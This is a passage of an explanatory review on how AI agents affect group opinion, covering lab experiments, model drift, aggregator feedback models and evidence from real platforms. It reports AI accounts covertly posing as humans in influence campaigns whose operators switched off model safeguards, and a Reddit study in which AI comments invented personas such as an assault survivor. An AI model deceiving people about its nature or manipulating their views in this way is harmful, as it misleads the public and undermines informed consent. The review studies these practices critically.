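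Agents don't narrow the range of ideas in every task. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) used a similar grid for writing stories, and its mixed networks eventually produced more varied stories than its AI-only ones. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players tried to find a hidden word, each starting with the previous player's best guess as a hint. Distinct words made up 37% of guesses in AI-only games and 58% in mixed games, and players in mixed games also came closest to the hidden word. The agents nearly always guessed words close to the hint, while people searched more widely.

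### Games that reward being different

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran the best-replicated test of how the share of agents affects a group, with eight groups at each share. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, groups of 20 players chose between two roads for 40 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on that road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Every round, a message named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers would probably switch to it. The agents, built on GPT-5.4 mini, almost never took the named road.

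| Agents among 20 players | How often people took the road the agents avoided | People's average trip | Agents' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 91% | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

In all-human groups, people took the named road 51% of the time. With five or ten agents, traffic stayed about as balanced as in all-human groups because people made up for the agents' habit. With 15 agents on the same road, the five people were too few to balance the traffic, so it was badly split. Groups with different shares of agents tended to fill at different stages of recruitment, so other explanations remain possible, but the imbalance rose with the share of agents in all eight sets of groups.

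People moved towards the agents' wording in the describing game and away from the agents' choices in the traffic game. In both games they did what was rewarded, and they did most of the adjusting because the agents changed little. Political beliefs are rarely rewarded in this way, so the results don't show which way people would move on a political question. People also adapted without knowing how many agents they faced. They estimated the share of AI players at 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

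An older experiment shows that simple bots can help a group that is stuck. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave networks of 20 players five minutes to choose among three colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. Groups often got stuck with some neighbours still matching and no player able to improve matters by changing colour alone.

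In some groups, bots filled three of the positions. They usually chose the colour that clashed least with their neighbours', but some picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Of the 30 all-human groups, 20 finished in time, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots with 10% randomness had the best-connected positions, 17 of 20 groups finished, with a median time of 103 seconds. Bots with no randomness, with 30% randomness or in other positions made no significant difference. A random choice creates new clashes, but it can also lead neighbours to change colours they otherwise had no reason to change.

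Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 groups in which three central positions kept fixed colours from a valid solution. These groups did about as well as those with slightly random bots, but someone had to solve the puzzle beforehand to choose the colours. In 20 further groups, players knew about the bots and finished about as quickly. In a later study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%.

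### Experiments that asked for opinions

In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024), students debated which of four diets best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. In each game, six players chatted in pairs for up to an hour and could change their answer after each chat. They earned one point for changing someone's mind and three for ending up with the most popular answer. In 17 of the 37 games, three of the players were agents built on GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the students learned this only afterwards.

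| Who could change their answer | After a chat with a person | After a chat with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13% (39 of 295) | 3% (4 of 134) |
| Agents | 32% (43 of 134) | 21% (152 of 720) |

The agents were unpersuasive and gave way easily, although some had instructions to be stubborn. Their weak persuasion is probably out of date, since newer models match or beat skilled human debaters, but newer models may still give way easily. In one-to-one debates in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the model's stance moved by 1.2 points on a rating scale while people's hardly moved. An agent with no instructions to hold its position may therefore move toward the people it talks to more than they move toward it, so operators who want a persistent agent have to make it persistent.

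*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on belief. In live sessions of 10 to 28 people held around the 2024 American election, 1,265 participants rated how far they believed political statements that were objectively true or false. They then saw three responses and could revise their rating. All three responses came from other participants in the control sessions, but in the other sessions one came from an AI agent that always argued for the correct answer, in a style chosen to suit the reader.

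Ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale with the agent and 0.10 without it. If people started about two points from the truth, the extra 0.25 points correspond to an influence weight of about 0.12 for one message. This is close to the estimates for a long argument, even though each reader also saw two other people's views. But the agent argued for the truth, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a false message would have worked as well.

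Participants next chose three accounts to follow, and 70% of those who had an agent followed it at least once. Proma and colleagues also report that the people these participants followed were more accurate, averaging 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 in the control sessions. That comparison isn't quite fair because it leaves out the most accurate account each participant followed, to keep the agent from distorting the result. This removes the agent for participants who followed it, leaving both people they followed, but removes the most accurate person for participants in control sessions. If people's accuracy typically varies by a point, this alone would create a difference of about 0.4 points whenever a participant followed the agent. The shift in beliefs doesn't have this problem.

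An agent can also change a discussion without changing anyone's opinion. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) studied groups of three with unannounced AI teammates that were either supportive or contrarian. In groups with two people, a contrarian agent lowered the quality of the discussion and made people feel less safe about speaking up, while a supportive one improved the discussion. If people who feel unsafe stop posting, a contrarian agent could start a spiral of silence without persuading anyone, though the study didn't test this. The bot in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) added arguments that groups of four or five people had missed, which widened the discussion even when the bot was labeled as AI.

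### Belief, number of groups and persistence

The experiments with several people and several agents or bots differ in what they can show about collective belief:

| Experiment | Did it measure belief? | Independent mixed groups | Were the agents persistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No, the wording of a description | 7, one per condition | Mostly in one group, by instruction |
| Gaubert and colleagues | No, what a group would accept | 1 | No |
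| Ezaki and colleagues | No, the choice of a road | 24, eight per share of agents | In practice, though not by instruction |
| Shirado and Christakis (2017) | No, the choice of a colour | 200 in the main experiment | Only in the 20 groups with fixed colours |
| Flamino and colleagues | Yes, stated opinions, with points at stake | 17 | No, they changed more readily than people |
| Proma and colleagues | Yes, ratings of political statements | Dozens of sessions | Yes, they always argued for the truth |

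The experiment by Proma and colleagues comes closest to testing persistent agents, but each agent wrote to only one person. No participant faced several agents that agreed with one another, and the share of agents never varied. None of the experiments covered here combined measured beliefs, many groups and several persistent agents that everyone can see.

Such an experiment would need fewer participants if the groups were smaller. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) randomly assigned 97 groups of three to work with or without an AI teammate, using only 224 students. Fifty groups of four people and two agents, plus 50 groups of six people, would take 500 participants. Asking participants again in private a month later would show whether the agents had changed their beliefs or only what they said in front of the group.

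## AI agents that think alike: common biases and feedback

AI agents can push a group in one direction without anyone intending it, even when no operator has given them a view to defend. Suppose a thousand people each set up an agent for their own purposes, and all the agents run on the same model. If that model's assessments of the evidence on nuclear power are a little too favourable, all thousand agents make the same mistake, and their errors add up instead of cancelling, even if none of the agents is persistent.

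### What a thousand similar agents are worth

Suppose n agents estimate a quantity, each is typically off by σ, and the errors of any two have correlation r (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical). The variance of the average estimate is

σ² × [r + (1−r)/n].

Adding agents shrinks the second term but not the first. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent agents:

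effective number = n / [1 + (n−1)r].

Suppose each agent's error has standard deviation σ and any two agents' errors have correlation r. However many agents there are, their average estimate can't be more accurate than the average of 1/r independent agents. With σ = 10 and r = 0.2, the average of 1,000 agents is typically off by 4.5, compared with 0.3 if their errors were independent. The 1,000 correlated agents are together about as accurate as five independent ones, and adding a million more would barely reduce the error.

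Shared errors also make a group drift faster. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 equally influential members are AI agents, and each misreads other people's opinions by about one point. If the misreadings are independent, they mostly cancel, and the forum's average opinion drifts by about 0.01 points a round. If the misreadings are identical, the average drifts by 0.1 points a round, or 10 points in 100 rounds.

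In practice, different AI models' errors are highly correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy. Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to almost six independent ones, but those people had worked separately. Ten forum members who had read one another's posts would be equivalent to fewer.

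Using models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In Kohli's test, models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their errors had much less in common with those of small open models.

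However, a group with a low effective number can still be accurate. The majority vote of these three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of 11 models, equivalent to nearly four independent judges.

### How small models update

These tests measured models that worked alone. *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, the study in which stubborn agents kept AI groups from agreeing, also measured how eight small open models respond to another agent's opinion. In each exchange, the model saw a conversation in which it appeared to have already estimated how likely a claim was to be true. A user then passed on another agent's estimate, and the researcher recorded the model's new one. The 73,080 exchanges covered 45 claims, including true statements, unsettled ones and popular myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory.

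If an agent averages its estimate with another agent's, its new estimate must lie between the two old ones. In 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model, the new estimate fell outside that range, partly because the models changed their estimates even when they received no message. Counting only the moves that went against this spontaneous drift lowers the share to 4% to 38%. When the two estimates were far apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's estimate, which means a negative influence weight.

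The drift matters more than these irregular moves because it accumulates. The table shows how much an exchange changed the two agents' average estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agents averaged their estimates with equal weights, the change would be zero.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Did simulated groups end up believing false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
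| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | +0.23 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | +0.10 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | +0.07 | −0.03 | In 83% of runs |
| Gemma 2 (9) | +0.11 | −0.04 | No |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | +0.19 | −0.09 | No |

The two smallest models raised their estimates as much for false claims as for true ones, so they were agreeing rather than weighing evidence. Simulated groups of 10,000 agents built on these models ended with the same average belief whether it started at 0.3 or 0.7. In total, groups built on four of the eight models came to believe the false claims.

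The average drift doesn't fully predict the outcome. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model drifted slightly downwards on false claims, yet real groups of 12 such agents finished at 0.73. The drift probably depends on the group's current opinions, which a single average doesn't show.

The drift may also explain why the stubborn agents moved the average of these groups so little. If every other agent had moved halfway towards a random neighbour each round, stubborn agents making up 10% of the population would have closed almost four-fifths of the gap in the simulation's 30 rounds.

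Models can also switch positions abruptly as more of their peers disagree with them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents what share of their peers disagreed with them. The agents hardly reacted when the share was low but switched sharply once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did. Both models are now old, so the exact thresholds are less informative than the pattern of abrupt switching.

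### Discussions that tilt to one side

When AI agents tend to drift the same way, a balanced discussion can become one-sided. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Half strongly agreed that it does and half strongly disagreed. When the two camps talked to each other often, agents built on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreeing that it is the same ship, even when only 30% had agreed at the start. Agents built on Gemma 3 4B barely moved until the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, after which they also drifted towards agreeing where the camps were well mixed.

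The debates can't show whether the agents favoured this view of the ship or just tended to accept whatever statement they were discussing. Running them again with the opposite statement would help separate the two. In earlier work by Cau and colleagues, the effect of that change depended heavily on the model.

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the effect of discussion from the drift of individual agents. They gave 25 agents different roles and opinions on abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections, with equal numbers on each side. The agents discussed the topic for ten rounds, and in a matching run the same agents saw only their own earlier replies.

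Among agents that worked alone, the variance in opinions fell by 44%, almost all of it the first time they rewrote their answers. In the groups it fell by 70% to 86%, depending on the network, and the groups ended less diverse than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a view was on the same side, and the groups' opinions were on average further from neutral than at the start. Averaging would have brought these balanced groups near neutral. The scoring model tended to read opinions as more extreme than a human did, but it also scored the solo agents, whose opinions became milder.

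Fadel and colleagues also tried three changes to the agents' instructions and procedure. The most effective had each agent answer twice, with the opposing arguments in a different order, and change its view only if both answers moved in the same direction. All three preserved some diversity, but most groups still lost at least half their variance, usually about a round later than groups without the changes.

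### What changes with larger models

All these models had at most 9 billion parameters, except the two that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) tested six larger models. Ten agents with different characters, such as a rural mechanic who doubts electric cars, discussed electric car subsidies for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six questions, which gave it an opinion score between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of these scores started at 0.47.

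| Model | After 20 rounds of discussion | After 20 rounds of answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With five of the six models, the agents' opinions converged even though the agents never communicated. For Claude Opus 5, discussion made almost no difference. Someone who saw only the discussion would have concluded that the agents had persuaded one another.

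The classical rules of opinion change fit the larger models better than the small ones. The best fit for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 was the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people average the opinions around them but stay partly attached to their initial opinions. Gemini 3.7 Flash fit a rule in which every agent drifts towards the same position, which in this case was mild opposition to subsidies. But each condition had only three to five runs, and the best-fitting rule for two of the models changed when the topic was a four-day week.

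An agent assigned a firm view may not keep it. In a version with strongly committed characters, all the agents stayed on their own side when they answered alone. After discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents still did, compared with all of the GPT-4.1 agents.

The most worrying result from the small models was that groups of them convinced each other of something false. This study can't show whether frontier models would do the same, because it used policy questions without a correct answer. It also didn't include people, who might resist a drift that the agents share.

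### An aggregator that learns from its own readers

People don't need to meet AI agents in a discussion to come under the influence of a shared model. They can consult the same chatbot separately, and its developers can then retrain it on what people write. An aggregator is an AI system that learns from a population's opinions in this way and returns a summary to the same population. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add one to the DeGroot rule. Two equations describe what happens each round:

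aggregator's next output = ρ × (its current output) + (1−ρ) × (weighted average of people's opinions)

person's next opinion = (1−β) × (weighted average of the opinions they see) + β × (aggregator's current output)

The training weights in the first equation measure how much each person's opinion counts in the training data. The number ρ measures how slowly the aggregator updates, and β measures how strongly it influences a person.

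Everyone eventually agrees. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between this consensus and the unweighted average of the starting opinions. They use the unweighted average as the standard because each person starts with an equally reliable, independent estimate of the truth, and nobody receives new information later.

Suppose a majority of 200 people start with a belief of 100 and a minority of 100 people start with a belief of 0. The best estimate is the average, 66.7. People are four times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, so majority members give the minority only a ninth of their attention. Without an aggregator, the group agrees on 75, a learning gap of 8.3.

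The next version of the example adds an aggregator that counts everyone equally, keeps 10% of its old output each round, and has an influence weight of 0.1 on everyone. Its first output, based on the starting opinions, is 66.7, which is correct. By the next round, people have talked to one another, and the minority has moved from 0 to 33.3 while the majority has moved only to 88.9. The aggregator's output, updated with these opinions, rises to 70. This output spreads the network's distortion to everyone, and the group settles at 73.3.

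The result depends on who uses the aggregator and how fast it updates:

| Influence weight of the aggregator | Consensus if it keeps 10% of its output | Consensus if it keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on both groups | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| 0.5 on the majority, 0.01 on the minority | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.01 on the majority, 0.5 on the minority | 77.4 | 67.7 |

The fast aggregator helps when the majority relies on it, because majority members then get more of the minority's information than they would from their own contacts. When mainly the minority relies on it, the minority absorbs the majority's view faster, and the group ends up further from the truth than it would without an aggregator. The slow aggregator helps in all three cases.

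The main theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues shows the same pattern. They ask whether any training weights improve learning for every combination of influence weights and across a range of segregation levels, all higher than in this example. Practically none do if ρ is below a threshold, but a range of weights works above it. The threshold depends on group sizes and the range of segregation, so no single updating speed is safe everywhere.

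Slow updating works here because the aggregator behaves almost like a persistent agent that holds its first output. It therefore needs a good first output. If 90% of the training weight goes to the majority, which is two-thirds of the population, the fast aggregator leads the first group in the table to 78.0 and the slow one leads it to 88.8. A slow aggregator would also be late to reflect real news, a drawback the model leaves out because all the information exists at the start.

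### Why local aggregators do better

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global aggregator with two local ones. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A group starts at the correct answer, here 100, on its own topic and at 0 on the other. A local aggregator learns about a topic only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. In the example below, each aggregator keeps 10% of its output. The global aggregator has an influence weight of 0.1, and each local one has a weight of 0.2 on the informed group and 0.1 on the other.

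| | Consensus on the majority's topic | Consensus on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 75 | 25 |
| One global aggregator | 73 | 27 |
| Two local aggregators | 82 | 44 |

A global aggregator with the same training weights for both topics can only shift influence from one group to the other. Any gain on the majority's topic comes with an equal loss on the minority's, so the first two rows each add up to 100. The local aggregators improve results on both topics because each gives all its training weight to the people who know the answer.

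That advantage comes from assuming that the designers of a local aggregator know which group is informed. A global aggregator could use the same knowledge by weighting people differently on each topic. The result is therefore more an argument against ignoring expertise than against large models themselves.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In the aggregator model, people receive all their information at the start. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that feedback between people and a model can entrench a false belief even if everyone keeps receiving new evidence.

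In one mathematical model, each person adds up their own evidence and the AI's, and the AI adds up everyone's. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's by a factor λ₂. With N−1 people, beliefs reach the truth if (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1 and never do if it is larger.

Suppose there are 100 people and both factors are 0.12. One unit of a person's confidence reaches the model as 0.12 units and returns to each of the 100 people as 0.0144, or 1.44 units in total. Everyone mistakes this for new evidence and passes it on again. The echo therefore grows by 44% per round trip, while fresh evidence adds a constant amount each round. As a result, the first few observations, including their chance errors, outweigh everything that comes later.

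With millions of users, the threshold looks easy to cross only if the model becomes more confident with every person it learns from. If it averaged people's confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N−1), and lock-in would require people to trust the model more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each source tends to fall as a group grows.

The evidence from simulation is weaker than the theorem. In a simulation, 100 agents repeatedly consulted an authority that summarized their views, and on all four topics they converged near one end of the scale. But the agents and the authority all ran on GPT-4.1 nano, and every run included the authority. The agents might have converged without it, as many did in the later experiments that tested this.

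Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. This variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downwards, consistent with the hypothesis. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They don't know what caused the drops. Users' questions are also an indirect measure of their beliefs, since people may ask different questions without changing their minds.

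### When a shared source corrects shared errors

One objection is that people share errors too, and a common source can correct them. If 100 people are typically off by 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average is typically off by 4.6. Following a single source that is typically off by 3 would be more accurate, even though they would then all share its errors.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can also move beliefs towards the truth. In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, an agent that argued for the correct answer made people's beliefs more accurate. Groups of 12 Llama 3.1 8B agents lowered their belief in popular myths to 0.14, so a drift that all agents share can also lead towards the truth. Qiu and colleagues themselves list fact-checking as a force against lock-in, along with model abilities that don't come from human opinions. They leave open whether these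 forces would be strong enough to prevent it.

The answer is likely to differ between subjects, because the same models can be much more accurate on one subject than another. On a second set of comparisons, about the safety of responses, the three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right only 71% of the time on average, and their errors were still correlated at 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for the majority vote of five small open models.

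## Evidence from real platforms

Reports about AI agents on social networks often run four claims together:

1. Presence: agents were active on the platform.
2. Exposure: people saw what the agents posted.
3. Individual change: some of those people changed their minds.
4. Collective change: the distribution of opinion moved, compared with where it would have been without the agents.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because an effect can shrink a lot from one to the next. Suppose 1,000 agents post for a month in a country of 10 million adults, and 1% of the adults each read five of the posts. With an influence weight of 0.01 per post, each reader moves about 5% of the way to the agents' view. If the gap is 50 points, each reader moves about 2.5 points, but the national average moves only 0.025 points. Detecting that change would require polling millions of people.

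### Agents in the 2026 campaigns

The most direct reports of autonomous agents date from September 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) describes state-backed campaigns by Iran and China and two more by Israeli companies. American officials and security researchers told the reporters that the operators built agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases switched off the safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated their messages. The officials said this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, but called the campaigns crude.

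The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, ran accounts that commented on the coming Israeli election. An American official said there were thousands of them. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research and that about 1,000 of them worked (quoted from the same investigation in The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. That fits a test better than an attempt to help one side, but the operator could also have wanted to inflame the argument.

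In October, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. This and the account by Frenkel and colleagues can both be right, because the two describe different things. For Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, a swarm has to adapt as it goes, as in the earlier paper on synthetic consensus, and its agents must divide up tasks among themselves. A centrally managed network of fake personas doesn't count. Frenkel and colleagues report that agents created accounts and coordinated posts, but not that they learned from people's reactions or divided up the work. Their article does quote an August report by Meta about automated systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content", so some adaptation may already be happening. The article's sources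 are also mostly anonymous, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how autonomous the agents were.

Schroeder and Lutscher's team expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI supplies volume and translation. *Generative propaganda* (2025) studies an existing example, DC Weekly. This site, part of a Russian influence network, posed as an American news outlet and used AI to rewrite other outlets' articles. According to Schroeder and colleagues' summary, the site published more after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. However, the AI was a writing tool and did not take part in discussions.

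The same distinction limits what researchers can learn by detecting AI-written text. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, planted GPT-written messages among real posts to test several detectors, then looked for clusters of suspected AI text by user, time and topic. In posts about the 2024 American presidential election, the study found increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity. A detector that mislabels a constant share of human posts wouldn't produce such a rise by itself. But a post that a person polished with a chatbot can look the same to the detector as an agent's post, and many people post about the same news at the same time without coordinating. The study is therefore better evidence of AI-written text than of autonomous agents.

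### How many people saw the accounts

The Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. Even if every follower were a real American adult, that would be about 0.03% of the adult population, and following an account doesn't mean reading it. But people can see a comment under a politician's post without following the commenter. Sellek said that IntelEye's agents weren't very successful at raising engagement, though the company has an interest in playing down their effect.

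A large number of accounts doesn't mean that many people see their posts. In August 2026, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that only 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, the subject that drew attention to the announcement. DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, also gives figures for six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. The most successful tweet drew 31,303 engagements (reactions such as likes and shares), so a network can occasionally produce a popular tweet even if most of its tweets get no likes.

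Those networks predate today's agents, which write better and can reply to people. In another article, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### The Zurich test on Reddit

The best-known covert test of change in individuals' views on a real platform took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes or seriously challenges their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there for about four months. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

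The reported success rates were 17% for generic AI comments and 18% for comments tailored to the author's apparent age, gender and politics, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The small gain from tailoring agrees with the British persuasion trial. Even the least successful of the three kinds of AI comment reportedly did about three times as well as people, so the overall AI rate should be at least roughly 9%, but 137 deltas for 1,783 comments is only 7.7%. The percentages must therefore leave out some comments or count something other than comments. If the human rate is per comment, 7.7% is still more than twice as high.

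Deltas also have several weaknesses as a measure of changed minds:

- They don't show how far someone moved or whether the change lasted, so they can't be converted into an influence weight.
- People post on this forum because they want to hear counterarguments. This probably helps to explain why the result looks so much stronger than that of the eight-week covert chatbot trial.
- An author who was ready to reconsider might have awarded the delta to a human commenter if the AI had stayed away. The test had no threads in which the researchers deliberately held the AI back, so it can't show how many changes of mind were additional.
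- Some accounts invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, for example, and others posed as doctors or lawyers. The test can't separate the force of the arguments from the force of false testimony.

The agents weren't autonomous either, since the researchers reviewed every comment. Nobody measured whether other readers of a thread changed their views, so the test provides no evidence of collective change.

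The forum's users hadn't consented, and its rules banned undisclosed AI accounts. The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting the data. They also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reproduces a statement in which the researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking them. The moderators called the test psychological manipulation and asked the university to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to suppress the results. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the figures come from a preliminary write-up, and no finished paper explains how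 they fit together.

### Awards from human and bot accounts

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, ran a much simpler experiment on Reddit. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave awards worth $1 to people who had written posts or comments in 12 general-interest forums. Each award came from an account that presented itself as a person or a bot. A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or morals, or said that the recipient had won a lottery. With a control group that received nothing, this made nine groups of about 270 people each.

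The awards didn't make people post more. People who won the bot's lottery wrote less over the next 12 hours than the control group. That result is weak because nine groups make 36 possible pairs, so chance alone would make one or two pairs differ at the 5% level for each outcome, and the reported p-values don't correct for this. Oda and colleagues also say that the experiment may have been too small to detect weak effects, and that they ran it without participants' informed consent.

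The experiment measured behaviour rather than belief, and it avoided politics. Its accounts sent fixed messages, so it tested scripted bots rather than agents that can argue. Its most relevant finding may be that authors were more likely to reply to the apparent human than to the bot. If this holds for agents too, an agent that hides that it is an AI will find it easier to start the long conversations in which influence weights are highest.

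### An openly AI account

Grok, the AI model built into X, takes part in public discussions openly as an AI. Any user can tag it in a thread, and it replies there publicly. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. Only 23% of users in the sample appeared more than once. Bobek and colleagues interpret this as shallow adoption, but they sampled Grok's replies at random, so someone who asked ten questions could easily appear only once.

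AI replies with small audiences can also add up to many views. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.6 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a similar account run by Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two accounts, implying more than 20 million in total. If half of those interactions led to replies with at least 44 views each, the replies received over 400 million views. A single persuasive post can reach more people than a typical Grok reply, but few other participants post in millions of threads, and the model can repeat the same error across them.

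Grok's accuracy is hard to judge because professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed among themselves 59.3% of the time, according to updated results cited in *Fact-check?* (2026).

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks meaningfully changed how accurate individual participants' beliefs were. However, participants were shown the fact-checks, whereas users of X may scroll past them. On X itself, Bobek and colleagues studied Community Notes, a system through which users collectively write and rate corrections. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to attract requests for a note, or to receive notes that users rated helpful. Grok may therefore inform the person who asks without setting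 off a wider correction, although the study couldn't test cause and effect.

### Russian accounts in 2016

Studies of older campaigns have come closer to measuring an effect on a population. During the 2016 American election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed American Twitter users repeatedly and linked their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was highest among strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

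This is good evidence against a large direct effect on the people who saw the posts. It is weaker evidence about the whole population, because it compares people who were more exposed with those who were less exposed. If the first group passes a view on to the second, the difference between them shrinks even though both groups' beliefs have shifted.

The earlier example of Ana, Ben and a persistent agent shows how misleading the comparison can be. Only Ben hears the agent, but after 20 rounds it has brought both of them close to its view. Ben has moved from 50 to 97.5 and Ana from 0 to 96.4. A study that compared their changes would find that Ana moved about twice as far as Ben, which would wrongly suggest that the agent had discouraged Ben from adopting its view.

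That possibility doesn't make a large hidden effect likely, because indirect influence has to start with people who see the posts, and most users saw few or none. The study could also have missed effects on other platforms, or effects too small for a survey to detect. The people running the Russian accounts couldn't hold thousands of long conversations at once, so the result may not apply to agents that can.

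A platform that found a network of agents could run a better test by removing them from some randomly chosen communities a few weeks before the others. Comparing opinion between whole communities, rather than between individuals, would also capture indirect effects, as long as the communities had little contact with one another.

### Stories that changed the subject

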